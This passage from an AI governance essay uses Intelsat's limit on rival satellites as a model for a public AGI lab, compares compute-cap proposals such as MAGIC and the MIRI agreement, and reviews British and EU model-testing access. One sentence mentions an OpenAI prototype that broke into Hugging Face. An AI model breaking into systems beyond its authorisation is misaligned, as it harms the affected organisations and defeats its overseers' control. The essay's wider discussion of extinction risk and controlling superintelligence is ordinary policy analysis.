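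The negotiators never defined significant economic harm. They chose "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any", according to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A procedure adopted in 1977 required the applicant to forecast its traffic. Intelsat then compared its own projected costs and charges with and without that traffic, but it never set a limit on acceptable harm. In the mid-1980s Intelsat's director general proposed firmer criteria, including a ceiling on diverted traffic. The board did not adopt them, and the United States opposed any test based on rigid numbers.

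By 1986 Intelsat had considered six separate international systems under Article XIV(d) and found that none would do it significant harm. The first was an American system for ships, which it approved in 1974. Its reasons in some of the later cases, including two that used domestic satellites, were these:

| Proposed use | Year considered | Why Intelsat expected little harm |
|---|---|---|
| European regional system | 1979 | Distances were short and land lines already existed |
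| Palapa, serving South-East Asia | 1979 | Reaching remote places through Intelsat would have been uneconomical |
| Arabsat, serving the Arab League | 1980 | The traffic would otherwise have used land lines |
| Algeria's use of the Soviet system Intersputnik | 1980 | Little traffic would leave Intelsat |
| American and Canadian domestic satellites linking the two countries | 1982 | Customers would have found Intelsat too expensive |
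| American television for Bermuda | 1982 | Bermuda was small and had limited resources |

This record does not prove that the test was useless, since it may have deterred others from proposing systems. But the test had not yet been applied to a serious competitor. Most of these applicants were member governments or their telephone companies, asking fellow owners to approve systems for traffic that Intelsat was unlikely to carry.

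Even a finding of serious harm would have been only a recommendation. Intelsat held that members had to consider it in good faith and explain any decision to ignore it. The United States held that it would not be bound by a negative finding if it had met its obligations in good faith. The Assembly could expel a country that broke the treaty, but Schwartz thought it unlikely to expel the United States, because that would have disrupted world communications and damaged Intelsat.

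### The 1984 decision

According to the FCC, five American companies applied to run international satellites between March 1983 and May 1984. Most wanted to carry television and private business traffic between North America and Europe, using small, inexpensive dishes. The fifth, PanAmSat, planned to serve Latin America. Its founder, René Anselmo, ran a Spanish-language television network and had struggled to get space on Intelsat's satellites at a reasonable price. Trouble showing the 1982 World Cup persuaded him to build his own system, according to Next TV's *The Little Satellite Company That Could*.

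President Reagan sided with the companies. In November 1984 he declared in *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* (Reagan, 1984) that separate systems were "required in the national interest" and ordered officials to consult Intelsat about them. A government review had concluded that American demand for advanced services was outrunning what Intelsat offered, although Schwartz notes that the review was vague about which services were missing. Satellites had also become cheap enough for private companies to afford a global system. Gleason (1997) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform* that the decision met with hostility at Intelsat, where most of the owners were national monopolies.

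The limit on rivals also became less valuable to the United States, which had asked for it, as other members used Intelsat more and their ownership shares grew with their use. The American share had fallen to about a quarter by 1990, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. If an American rival had taken $100 million a year in profit from Intelsat, the American owner would have borne about $60 million of that loss under the founding shares but only $25 million in 1990, while the rival's gain would have stayed in the United States.

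### How American law kept the limit alive

When the FCC conditionally authorised separate satellite systems in July 1985, it initially protected most of Intelsat's telephone business by barring them from connecting to public telephone networks. Ordinary telephone calls accounted for about 90 per cent of the voice circuits forecast for 1988 on the routes concerned. Carriers that broke the rule could lose their permission to use the new satellites, so the US licensing condition gave the limit a force that the treaty alone had not provided.

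The FCC also defined harm in its own way. It compared Intelsat's return to its investors with the return on a risk-free investment and with the higher return they would normally expect for taking Intelsat's level of risk. If those two benchmarks were 5 and 12 per cent, a return of 8 per cent would count as economic harm, but only a return below 5 per cent would count as significant economic harm. A rival could therefore take much of Intelsat's profit without breaching the limit.

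PanAmSat launched its first satellite in June 1988. Anselmo had bought it for $48 million, 60 per cent of its original price, after another customer cancelled, and had insured it for only half its value. He had no customers, and he held landing rights (permission to serve a country) in only seven countries, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). SpaceDaily's *PanAmSat Hits 10 Years Since PAS1* describes a boycott of private operators by Intelsat and its members.

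Many of Intelsat's owners were also national regulators, so they could keep competitors out of their own countries. GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996) reports that, according to satellite companies, some countries licensed ground stations only if they used Intelsat, charged prohibitive fees or refused to provide radio frequencies. These barriers did not depend on Article XIV(d), and some remained after the United States had opened its own market.

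Even so, PanAmSat's satellite was almost full by 1991. That November the American government let private systems connect business lines to the public telephone network and promised full competition by 1997. "In five years, the monopoly ends, period," Anselmo told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Systems to Compete With Intelsat* (1991). The State Department had been more cautious because it feared diplomatic trouble if the United States appeared to undermine Intelsat.

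Intelsat's members also helped loosen the limit. They repeatedly found that private systems could carry more traffic without doing significant harm, and the United States relaxed its restrictions in response. Eventually, an American system had to show that it would do no economic harm only if it planned to put more than 8,000 standard telephone circuits on a satellite. In April 1997 the Assembly stopped considering economic harm.

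### Privatisation

Private satellite companies then wanted Intelsat to become an ordinary company, because it was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. They also suspected its owners of favouring it when acting as regulators. Some of Intelsat's owners wanted the same change so that it could respond faster to competitors. Hecker (2005) told Congress in *Telecommunications* that an organisation that needed agreement among more than 100 countries could not do so quickly.

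Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would privatise. In March 2000 Congress made Intelsat's American licences conditional on full privatisation, and in July 2001 Intelsat transferred almost all its assets to a private company. The former owners received shares in proportion to their investment, and four private investors bought the company in 2005. It later merged with PanAmSat, and the FCC concluded that the deal was unlikely to harm the public.

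### Prices and service

GAO could not measure how much competition had lowered prices, because usable data on prices and costs were generally unavailable. The clearest comparison is for television, where PanAmSat charged about $1,300 for an hour of satellite time in the 1990s and COMSAT charged $2,630, according to FlightGlobal. COMSAT was the only company allowed to sell Intelsat capacity from the United States, so its markup may explain part of the difference. GAO found that by 1996 broadcasters could choose among satellite systems for regional television, but that Intelsat still dominated broadcasts across oceans.

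In telephony, Intelsat's main competitor was undersea cable. A transatlantic cable laid in 1965 cost $365,000 per voice path, but the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, cost $3,600, and a later pair cost about $1,000. Fibre also avoided the echoes and delays of satellite calls. The United States had required its carriers to send some traffic through Intelsat even when they owned cables, but dropped that policy in 1988. Article XIV(d) covered only satellites, so it did not protect Intelsat from competition by cable.

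In the same year, *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (Johnson 1988) predicted that competition would put Intelsat under financial stress and advised it to stop charging the same prices everywhere. Supporters of uniform prices said the policy made service affordable for poor countries, which private operators might ignore. Forethought argues that uniform prices also spread the benefits of competition, because Intelsat had to cut its charges in poor countries when it cut them in rich ones. This helped poorer members but gave richer ones less reason to keep supporting Intelsat.

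Callers may not have received much of the saving. Gleason cited an economist's finding that 73 countries still relied entirely on satellites for international links in 1997. Their telephone companies were all state monopolies, and many of the operators that supposedly benefited from Intelsat's pricing charged the highest retail prices for international calls. Gleason was arguing for competition on behalf of the American government, but he was right that cheap wholesale capacity does not guarantee cheap calls.

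Private satellite companies did gain access to more countries. Most of the people interviewed for GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) credited trade agreements and the privatisation of national telephone companies, and few credited the American law that had forced Intelsat to privatise.

### Forethought's case for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought proposes early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match the best human experts at almost any economically valuable mental work. It cites Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. The United States could have built a satellite system alone but gained more political influence by sharing one, while its allies gained access to the technology and a say in running the system.

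The study also concludes from Intelsat that weighted voting could give the United States control of an AGI project and its allies real influence, and that a small founding group could start quickly under temporary rules. Intelsat took two years to negotiate and another five to cover the globe.

Governments can also steer a technology by founding such a project early. AT&T was developing satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. The US government pushed Intelsat towards satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which suited poorer countries better. Forethought suggests that an AGI project could similarly promote safe applications and prohibit unsafe ones.

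Forethought acknowledges several differences between satellites and AGI. AGI would have greater military importance, so governments would be less willing to share it. Governments led early satellite development, while private companies lead in AI. The United States also depends on companies in allied countries for its AI chips, especially the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. This dependence could give allies more bargaining power but slow negotiations.

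The study does not claim that an international AGI project would be desirable. It leaves membership, votes and enforcement to later work, including the philosopher William MacAskill's 2026 design for one. It concentrates on Intelsat's early years, but the later history of Article XIV(d) matters more for whether a public lab would help control private developers.

### The leader was inside Intelsat

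Intelsat began with the best satellite technology, which the United States made available to it, so members gave up little by agreeing to restrict rivals. By contrast, the leading AI developers and their home government are outside EFAI. If European countries restricted OpenAI's sales to protect EFAI, their citizens would lose access to better systems while OpenAI continued to train models in California.

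The United States also controlled the rockets. A 1965 presidential order barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and Europe had no launcher until 1979. In the early years this was probably a stronger barrier than the treaty, since a country could ignore a recommendation under the treaty but still needed a rocket. Control of advanced chips could limit rivals in AI in the same way, but the countries that design and make the chips would have to take part. EFAI includes the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, but not Taiwan or the United States.

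### Protecting revenue does not make AI safer

Article XIV(d) protected Intelsat's income, so a rival passed the test if it took few customers. An AI company that trained a dangerous system and kept it in-house would easily pass a similar test, because it would sell nothing. The OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face would have done a public lab no economic harm. The same test could block a safe and popular product that competed with the lab.

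The treaty's technical check is a better model for AI. A new satellite can interfere with another's signals, which harms people who never agreed to the risk. Applicants therefore had to provide details of a system before using it, and Intelsat's engineers worked with them to reduce interference to an acceptable level. Nearly every operator benefits from a rule like this, and countries still coordinate radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union. The AI equivalent would require developers to show a public body that they can contain a system before they train it or use it internally. An adverse finding would have to be binding, unlike Intelsat's recommendations.

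A national security exemption like Intelsat's would also be much more dangerous in AI. Military satellites took little business from a commercial telephone system, but a military AI project could pose the very risks the rules were meant to control.

### What happens when the strongest member changes its mind

Intelsat is evidence against the idea that a public project always weakens control of private actors. Its owners lost money when a rival took their traffic, so they wanted legal limits on rivals, and those limits would hardly have existed without the project. For a rule of this kind, p was negative, but R, the reduction in catastrophic risk from the rule, was zero.

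Public ownership could have the opposite effect in Europe, where EFAI's founders want the lab to produce private start-ups. A government with a financial stake in an industry may restrict private companies that threaten its investment and protect those that add to its value, regardless of how dangerous their systems are.

The limit on Intelsat's rivals weakened once the United States stopped supporting it. Cheap fibre would have eroded Intelsat's position anyway, but the 1984 decision allowed private satellites four years before the first transatlantic fibre cable. The other members had no practical way to stop this. A similar agreement on AI would be fragile if it depended on American support and Washington came to believe it was holding back American companies.

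Even so, the limit lasted 24 years, and the United States supported it fully for the first 11. If the most dangerous period in AI development is short, an agreement that held for a decade could still prevent a catastrophe. The harder part would be getting the United States to join while its companies are ahead. In 1964 the United States was trying to beat the Soviet Union and prevent an AT&T monopoly, and a joint project served both aims.

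When Intelsat became a company, governments kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to make sure the company still served every country without discrimination. ITSO (2025) says it now supervises the combined SES/Intelsat system. In *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), ITSO's director general complains that Intelsat refused to use the agreed funding formula and chose a much lower amount, leaving the supervisor "hamstrung". The agreement had left ITSO to negotiate its budget with the company it supervises. Governments that create an AI inspectorate should fund it from taxes or a compulsory levy, so that developers cannot weaken it by paying less.

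## Compute limits with a public lab as the only exempt developer

Intelsat's treaty limited rivals to protect the operator's income, but several AI proposals would cap private developers' training compute because large training runs may be dangerous. Only a public lab could exceed the cap, so it would eventually stop trailing private developers.

### The 1946 case against an agency that only inspects

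The idea of reserving dangerous work for one international body dates from the first months after Hiroshima. In January 1946 a US government committee asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. After seven weeks, the consultants unanimously rejected a ban on atomic weapons that relied on inspection alone (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*). The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the committee and of the consultants.

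Making nuclear fuel for power stations and making nuclear explosives for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers checking other people's records. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that an agency with only police duties would soon "not know enough to be able to recognize new elements of danger". Its inspectors would struggle to search for a factory that used a method they didn't know about.

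*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work. Only the Authority could mine uranium, run plants that made bomb material or study atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under licence, and the Authority would keep reviewing which work counted as dangerous. This would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because anyone else who opened a uranium mine would have broken the rule, whatever they meant to do with the ore.

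This is an early form of the argument that regulators need the expertise of a public lab. The consultants wanted the controlling agency to be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone trying to evade it, and the Authority was to meet that standard by doing work that was illegal for everyone else. EFAI, with a thirtieth of the computing power that Anthropic rents in one cluster, would not meet it. The 1946 argument therefore supports an exempt lab much better than a trailing one.

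Inspection has also worked better than the consultants expected. The IAEA has no monopoly on dangerous work, yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that it monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it helps enforce, generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, North Korea left it, and all four acquired the bomb. An AI inspectorate with a similar record would be valuable unless a single failure could be fatal.

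### MAGIC and its two thresholds

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, applied similar reasoning to AI. They thought testing a system after training was too late, because the system might become dangerous during training. They suggested two thresholds for training runs, measured in FLOP. A developer that reached the lower "Frontier Threshold" would face close monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by its own government. Runs that reached the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default, and only MAGIC could carry them out.

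They suggested 10^24 FLOP for the ban and gave no figure for the lower threshold. By CFG's estimate, OpenAI had already used ten times that much compute to train GPT-4. The ban would therefore have stopped companies from training another model with as much compute as GPT-4, or more.

Governments would first enforce the ban through cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers and already track how much each customer uses. Later, governments would register advanced chips and restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the machines that make them.

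MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If it succeeded, it would move on to stronger models; otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for safer designs, and that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central lab.

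The lab would also be secretive. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and staff who leaked could go to prison. One reason is that safety research can itself be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, anyone who stole the method could use it to make the largest models much more powerful. If governments ever made EFAI the exempt lab, its commitment to open science would therefore be a serious problem.

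*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first written for the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, describes the middle tier more fully. The tier's upper limit, the "moratorium threshold", is again 10^24 FLOP. Its lower limit is a "danger threshold", for which Miotti gives no number. Under this form of licensing, a company training between the two would first have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Development below the danger threshold would continue as before.

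Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to prove a system safe in this way. A strict regulator might therefore approve nothing, which would make the danger threshold the effective limit. A lenient one might accept weak evidence, so the middle tier would offer little protection.

MAGIC would also set and revise the compute limits from which it was exempt. Its researchers would know the most about what level of compute was dangerous, but they would also be deciding how much their rivals could use. If the lab feared losing staff or funding to private companies, it would have a reason to keep the limits low even if higher ones were safe.

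### Three ways to bring the companies in

Belfield avoids this conflict of interest by separating the two jobs. An International AI Agency would check that countries enforced their own rules on AI companies, while a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models at secure sites. The agency would then need some other way to keep its knowledge current, such as staff exchanges with the partnership, or it would run into the problem the 1946 consultants described.

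Exclusivity would come late in Belfield's plan. Governments would start with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He expects rising costs to help, because they might lead companies to join a joint project without a ban. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030, but it would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, which almost no company could pay for alone.

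Brundage proposes merging existing efforts in small steps. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent. Some promises would take effect only once enough others had made them, so nobody would take a large risk alone. The partners would work on secure data centres and safety research before pooling their most capable systems. He leaves open whether competing with the collaboration would be illegal. Without a ban, a company could join and still keep its best team on its own projects.

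Brundage lists protection from being "regulated out of existence or nationalized" among the reasons a company might join the merger. If companies join for that reason, the merger could easily become legitimacy cover. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced support for strict laws most when the whole industry took part, and a merger without a ban would be such a programme. However, a real merger would change how companies behave, so governments would have some reason to regulate less.

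William MacAskill set out a third design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He thinks most of the gain would come from combining a monopoly on developing AGI, even a short one, with limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A project with no close rival could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its lead.

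MacAskill's project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build its systems, so it would not have to catch up with them. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and says he would gladly trade time for control. That is a poor trade if the monopoly fails, because the project would have sped up a race it could not stop.

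In MacAskill's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty would let a member train a system above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the system could not do much AI research by itself. He warns that many of his details are surely wrong and does not plan to develop the idea further.

### The MIRI agreement, which exempts no lab

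Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Their November 2025 draft agreement would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its technical staff's decisions.

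| Activity | Rule in the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP but below these ceilings | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

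The limit on further training applies to systems that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published the weights. Nobody can recall those models, but governments can stop companies from greatly improving them. MAGIC has no separate limit on further training, so a company might keep strengthening an old model in steps that each stayed below the ceiling.

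The agreement creates no public lab. Its technical body could let specific projects, such as safety tests, medical technology or self-driving cars, exceed the ceiling under supervision, but public researchers would have no special right to these exceptions. A public project appears only among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. These include a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor and a record of several years in which researchers solved problems of controlling AI.

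Scher and colleagues put the lab last because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, including regulators and international bodies. If they are right, public ownership would not make a frontier lab safe. Hausenloy and colleagues could answer that MAGIC would stop if it could not prove its models safe, and that without competitors it could stop without falling behind. But MAGIC's member governments would be waiting for cures, profits and perhaps weapons, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the lab had really stopped. A halt with no exempt lab is safer in this respect, but an exempt lab would offer governments something in return for the ban.

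### One training run under each scheme

Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 H100s for 100 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is 50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 8,640,000 seconds, or about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Scheme | Threshold in FLOP | If a company does the run | If the public project does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10^24 | Illegal | Allowed |
| *Taking control* | 10^24 | Illegal | Allowed |
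| Belfield, early stages | 10^26 | Allowed after notice, later perhaps only with approval | Allowed under similar checks |
| Brundage | None stated | Allowed unless governments add a ban | Allowed once the partners agree on safety |
| MacAskill's draft treaty | 10^27 | Allowed without approval | Allowed |
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 | Illegal | Illegal without a special exception |

The run would pass 10^24 FLOP after about 14 hours. EFAI's yearly allowance of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP is nearly as large as the whole run, and EFAI would reach MIRI's ceiling in less than three days. If EFAI were MAGIC's exempt lab, it could legally train a model with 140 times the computing power allowed to any company. It would still have to overtake the models that companies had trained before the ban.

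MacAskill's threshold would not restrict this run, but a company could reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days with about 290,000 H100s. Anthropic's rent for xAI's cluster would cover 340,000 processors at $5 an hour each. Even the loosest of these limits could therefore restrict the largest companies now.

### Would the leading countries agree?

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. In their conclusion, they suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and build a treaty on them. Under Miotti's timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed within a year of the 2023 summit, but they did not. When the MIRI agreement appeared in a journal in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

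MIRI replies that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since no government would knowingly accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. In the meantime, countries could take less demanding steps, such as sharing information, to prepare for the full agreement. Miotti cites a 2023 poll in which 74 per cent of British voters wanted their government to stop AI from becoming superhuman. Such national polls are some evidence that voters would tolerate a ceiling, but not that rival governments would accept one together.

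MacAskill appeals to American self-interest. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, share the cost with allies and secure its supply of chips. If it refused, allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. He considers such threats unlikely today but plausible if governments believed AGI was close and might quickly lead to superintelligence.

The 1946 plan would have required much more of the leading country. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that the plan would eventually remove nearly every American advantage in atomic energy. To soften this, the plan would have let the United States hand over its knowledge and plants in stages and keep making bombs at first. The Baruch Plan, the version that the American government took to the United Nations, failed. Brundage thinks AI may go differently because companies rather than armies developed it and a few firms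 control the supply of advanced chips.

Washington is more likely to accept MacAskill's terms because they restrict it so little. But they make the limit depend on continued American support, and Intelsat's limit on rivals weakened when that support ended.

### Control of the only frontier system

A ban on rivals would give enormous power to whoever controlled the exempt lab. Brundage proposes keeping the machines together but sharing the decisions among many people. The public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, riskier decisions would need agreement from more people, and some of the decision-makers might be citizens chosen by lot.

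MacAskill relies more on physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and each founding country's leaders could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use it.

His voting rules might let the United States take even major decisions alone. It could take most decisions with its 52 per cent, while the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. In his main proposal, they would also need the support of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. But the draft treaty leaves out the second condition and lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent on offer and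 only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds.

Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, as few as one to ten people might control it. That is a good reason to prefer a shared public project to a private monopoly, but a weaker reason to prefer an exempt lab to a halt, since under a halt no one would have built such a system.

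### Better algorithms

The 1946 plan depended on the physical fact that only uranium could start the chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium controlled the bomb. Barnard and colleagues said the problem would be vastly harder if people might soon get atomic energy from clay or iron.

AI is closer to that harder case. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level that MIRI's inspectors would check. Training it on sixteen H100s under good conditions would take two years now, but only three days by then. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, saved about two years' worth of computing power by itself.

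Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the compute limit as methods improved. That could work for a while, but the limit would eventually be so low that governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues regret the ban but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make the ban easier to check.

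An exempt lab makes the problem harder, because it would employ many of those people to do research that could undermine the ceiling if it leaked. Brundage suggests dividing the lab's secrets among its staff so that no single leak gives away too much. He also thinks an outside breakthrough is unlikely to cancel the project's lead, which would come from having more chips and knowing algorithms that outsiders did not. He concedes that a lead may not help if some abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, are dangerous at any level of competition.

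### Checking compliance, and countries that stay outside

Under MAGIC's first method of enforcement, a cloud company can refuse a customer, but xAI and others that own their data centres could approve their own runs. MIRI's agreement would instead require every country to find its large chip clusters and declare them within 120 days. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

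Inspectors would need physical access, because there is no reliable way to monitor the use of today's chips remotely. Hardware that allows this might take two to five years to develop. Exempting only one lab would keep some of the simplicity that the 1946 consultants wanted, since any large training run elsewhere would be a violation. Inspectors would still have to watch the exempt lab, because it would have the chips, the staff and the legal excuse to train something its members had not approved.

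Countries that refuse to join are another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, others might catch up in a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition does not need every country, because it could use its control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services to deter and detect outside projects. This is convincing as long as the coalition controls the supply. But Brundage expects China to become much more self-sufficient in chips within several years, so a coalition without China would have limited time.

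Forethought proposes rewards as well as threats. Countries outside MacAskill's project that did not train above the threshold without permission would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rule would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so the project would have to secure its cooperation another way.

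EFAI's seven founding states could not run such a system alone. A ceiling that applied only to training on their territory would hold back Mistral and EFAI's own start-ups but not OpenAI, so EFAI might still trail labs elsewhere even if it led in Europe.

### If the lab comes first and the ceiling never follows

Hausenloy and colleagues, like Miotti, would start with national bans and create the lab afterwards. Belfield and Brundage would start with cooperation and make the lab exclusive later, if at all. Europe has also started with the lab, but has no plan for a compute cap.

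A government that founds the lab first may honestly intend to add the compute limit when the lab is ready. But a trailing lab may never seem ready, because the limit would deprive the public of better private systems, and that loss grows as the lab falls further behind. EFAI's computing allowance is fixed for five years. If the cost of frontier models keeps growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, the gap in spending will be about 12 times larger after two years. A minister who thinks the limit sacrifices too much in 2027 will probably find it harder to defend in 2029.

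A public lab that kept up with private developers could be worse than one that trailed them. Without its monopoly, MacAskill's project would be one more competitor, with government money and very large training runs. Suppose such a lab raised catastrophic risk by half a percentage point by speeding up the race, and a compute ceiling would cut that risk by ten percentage points. The lab would have to raise the chance of a ceiling by five percentage points to offset the risk it added. It might do so if its owners wanted limits on their rivals, as Intelsat's did, but EFAI's founders hope to create private companies.

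Governments could reduce the danger by letting the lab train large models only once the ceiling is in force. Until then, its charter would forbid training runs above, say, 10^25 FLOP, and the lab would study existing models. Its directors would then have a reason to campaign for the ceiling, and a minister could not present the lab as a substitute for the ceiling without admitting that the lab was waiting for the same law. If the US government refused to take part, the lab might wait forever, but this would be a modest loss for EFAI, which could not compete at the frontier anyway.

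## Access obligations in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain has a respected institute for testing private companies' AI models, but it can test them only if the companies agree. European Union law gives the European Commission a right of access, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. When companies cooperate, the British institute often sees models before release, while the Commission can mostly demand access only after a model has gone on sale.

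### The AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It started with £100 million for two years, which a recent Chatham House analysis says is less than major private labs spend in a week. By December 2026 it had £80 million a year. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, contrasted that with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. That is £1 for every £25,000. The ratio makes the institute look weaker than it is, because testing a model costs far less than building one.

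The institute's website listed more than 100 technical staff in 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has recruited very good specialists at lower salaries than companies pay, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Several other national institutes use its testing software. This record supports the view that a state can acquire AI expertise without training frontier models.

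Leading companies voluntarily let AISI test their models. In early September 2026 it tested Astra, a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks OpenAI itself rated "critical". By December AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

### Six weeks without Anthropic's models

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to American organisations. It did not submit the model to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Paul Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. But Anthropic did let METR (2026), an American non-profit, use the model for ten working days and see its written reasoning, so METR learned more about Mythos 5.1 before its release than the British government did.

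Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies launched more models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to show AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

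The Trump administration then reversed its decision, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Anthropic had started withholding models on 1 September, so the interruption for its systems was closer to six weeks.

A British access law would have solved only part of this problem. If it applied to models on sale in Britain, it could have covered Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to Americans. The companies would also have had to choose between a British law and a White House request. They might have obeyed the law, but the US government could have turned the request into an order. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, recalled that the US government's temporary export restrictions in June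 had covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### The promised British bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July, and ministers later said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but they never introduced one. Chatham House says the government focused instead on attracting American investment and bringing its business rules closer to those of the United States.

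By October 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was "overstating the position", since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Narayan's argument also leaves out models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

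Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, though such bills rarely pass without government support. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's controls on AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists among them the lack of a legal right to examine models and the lack of a power to halt their deployment.

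On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to submit models for independent testing. The government first wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which it hopes to secure while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham has kept open the option of acting at home before those talks finish, but there is still no government bill more than two years after the King's Speech.

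### Did the institute give ministers a reason to wait?

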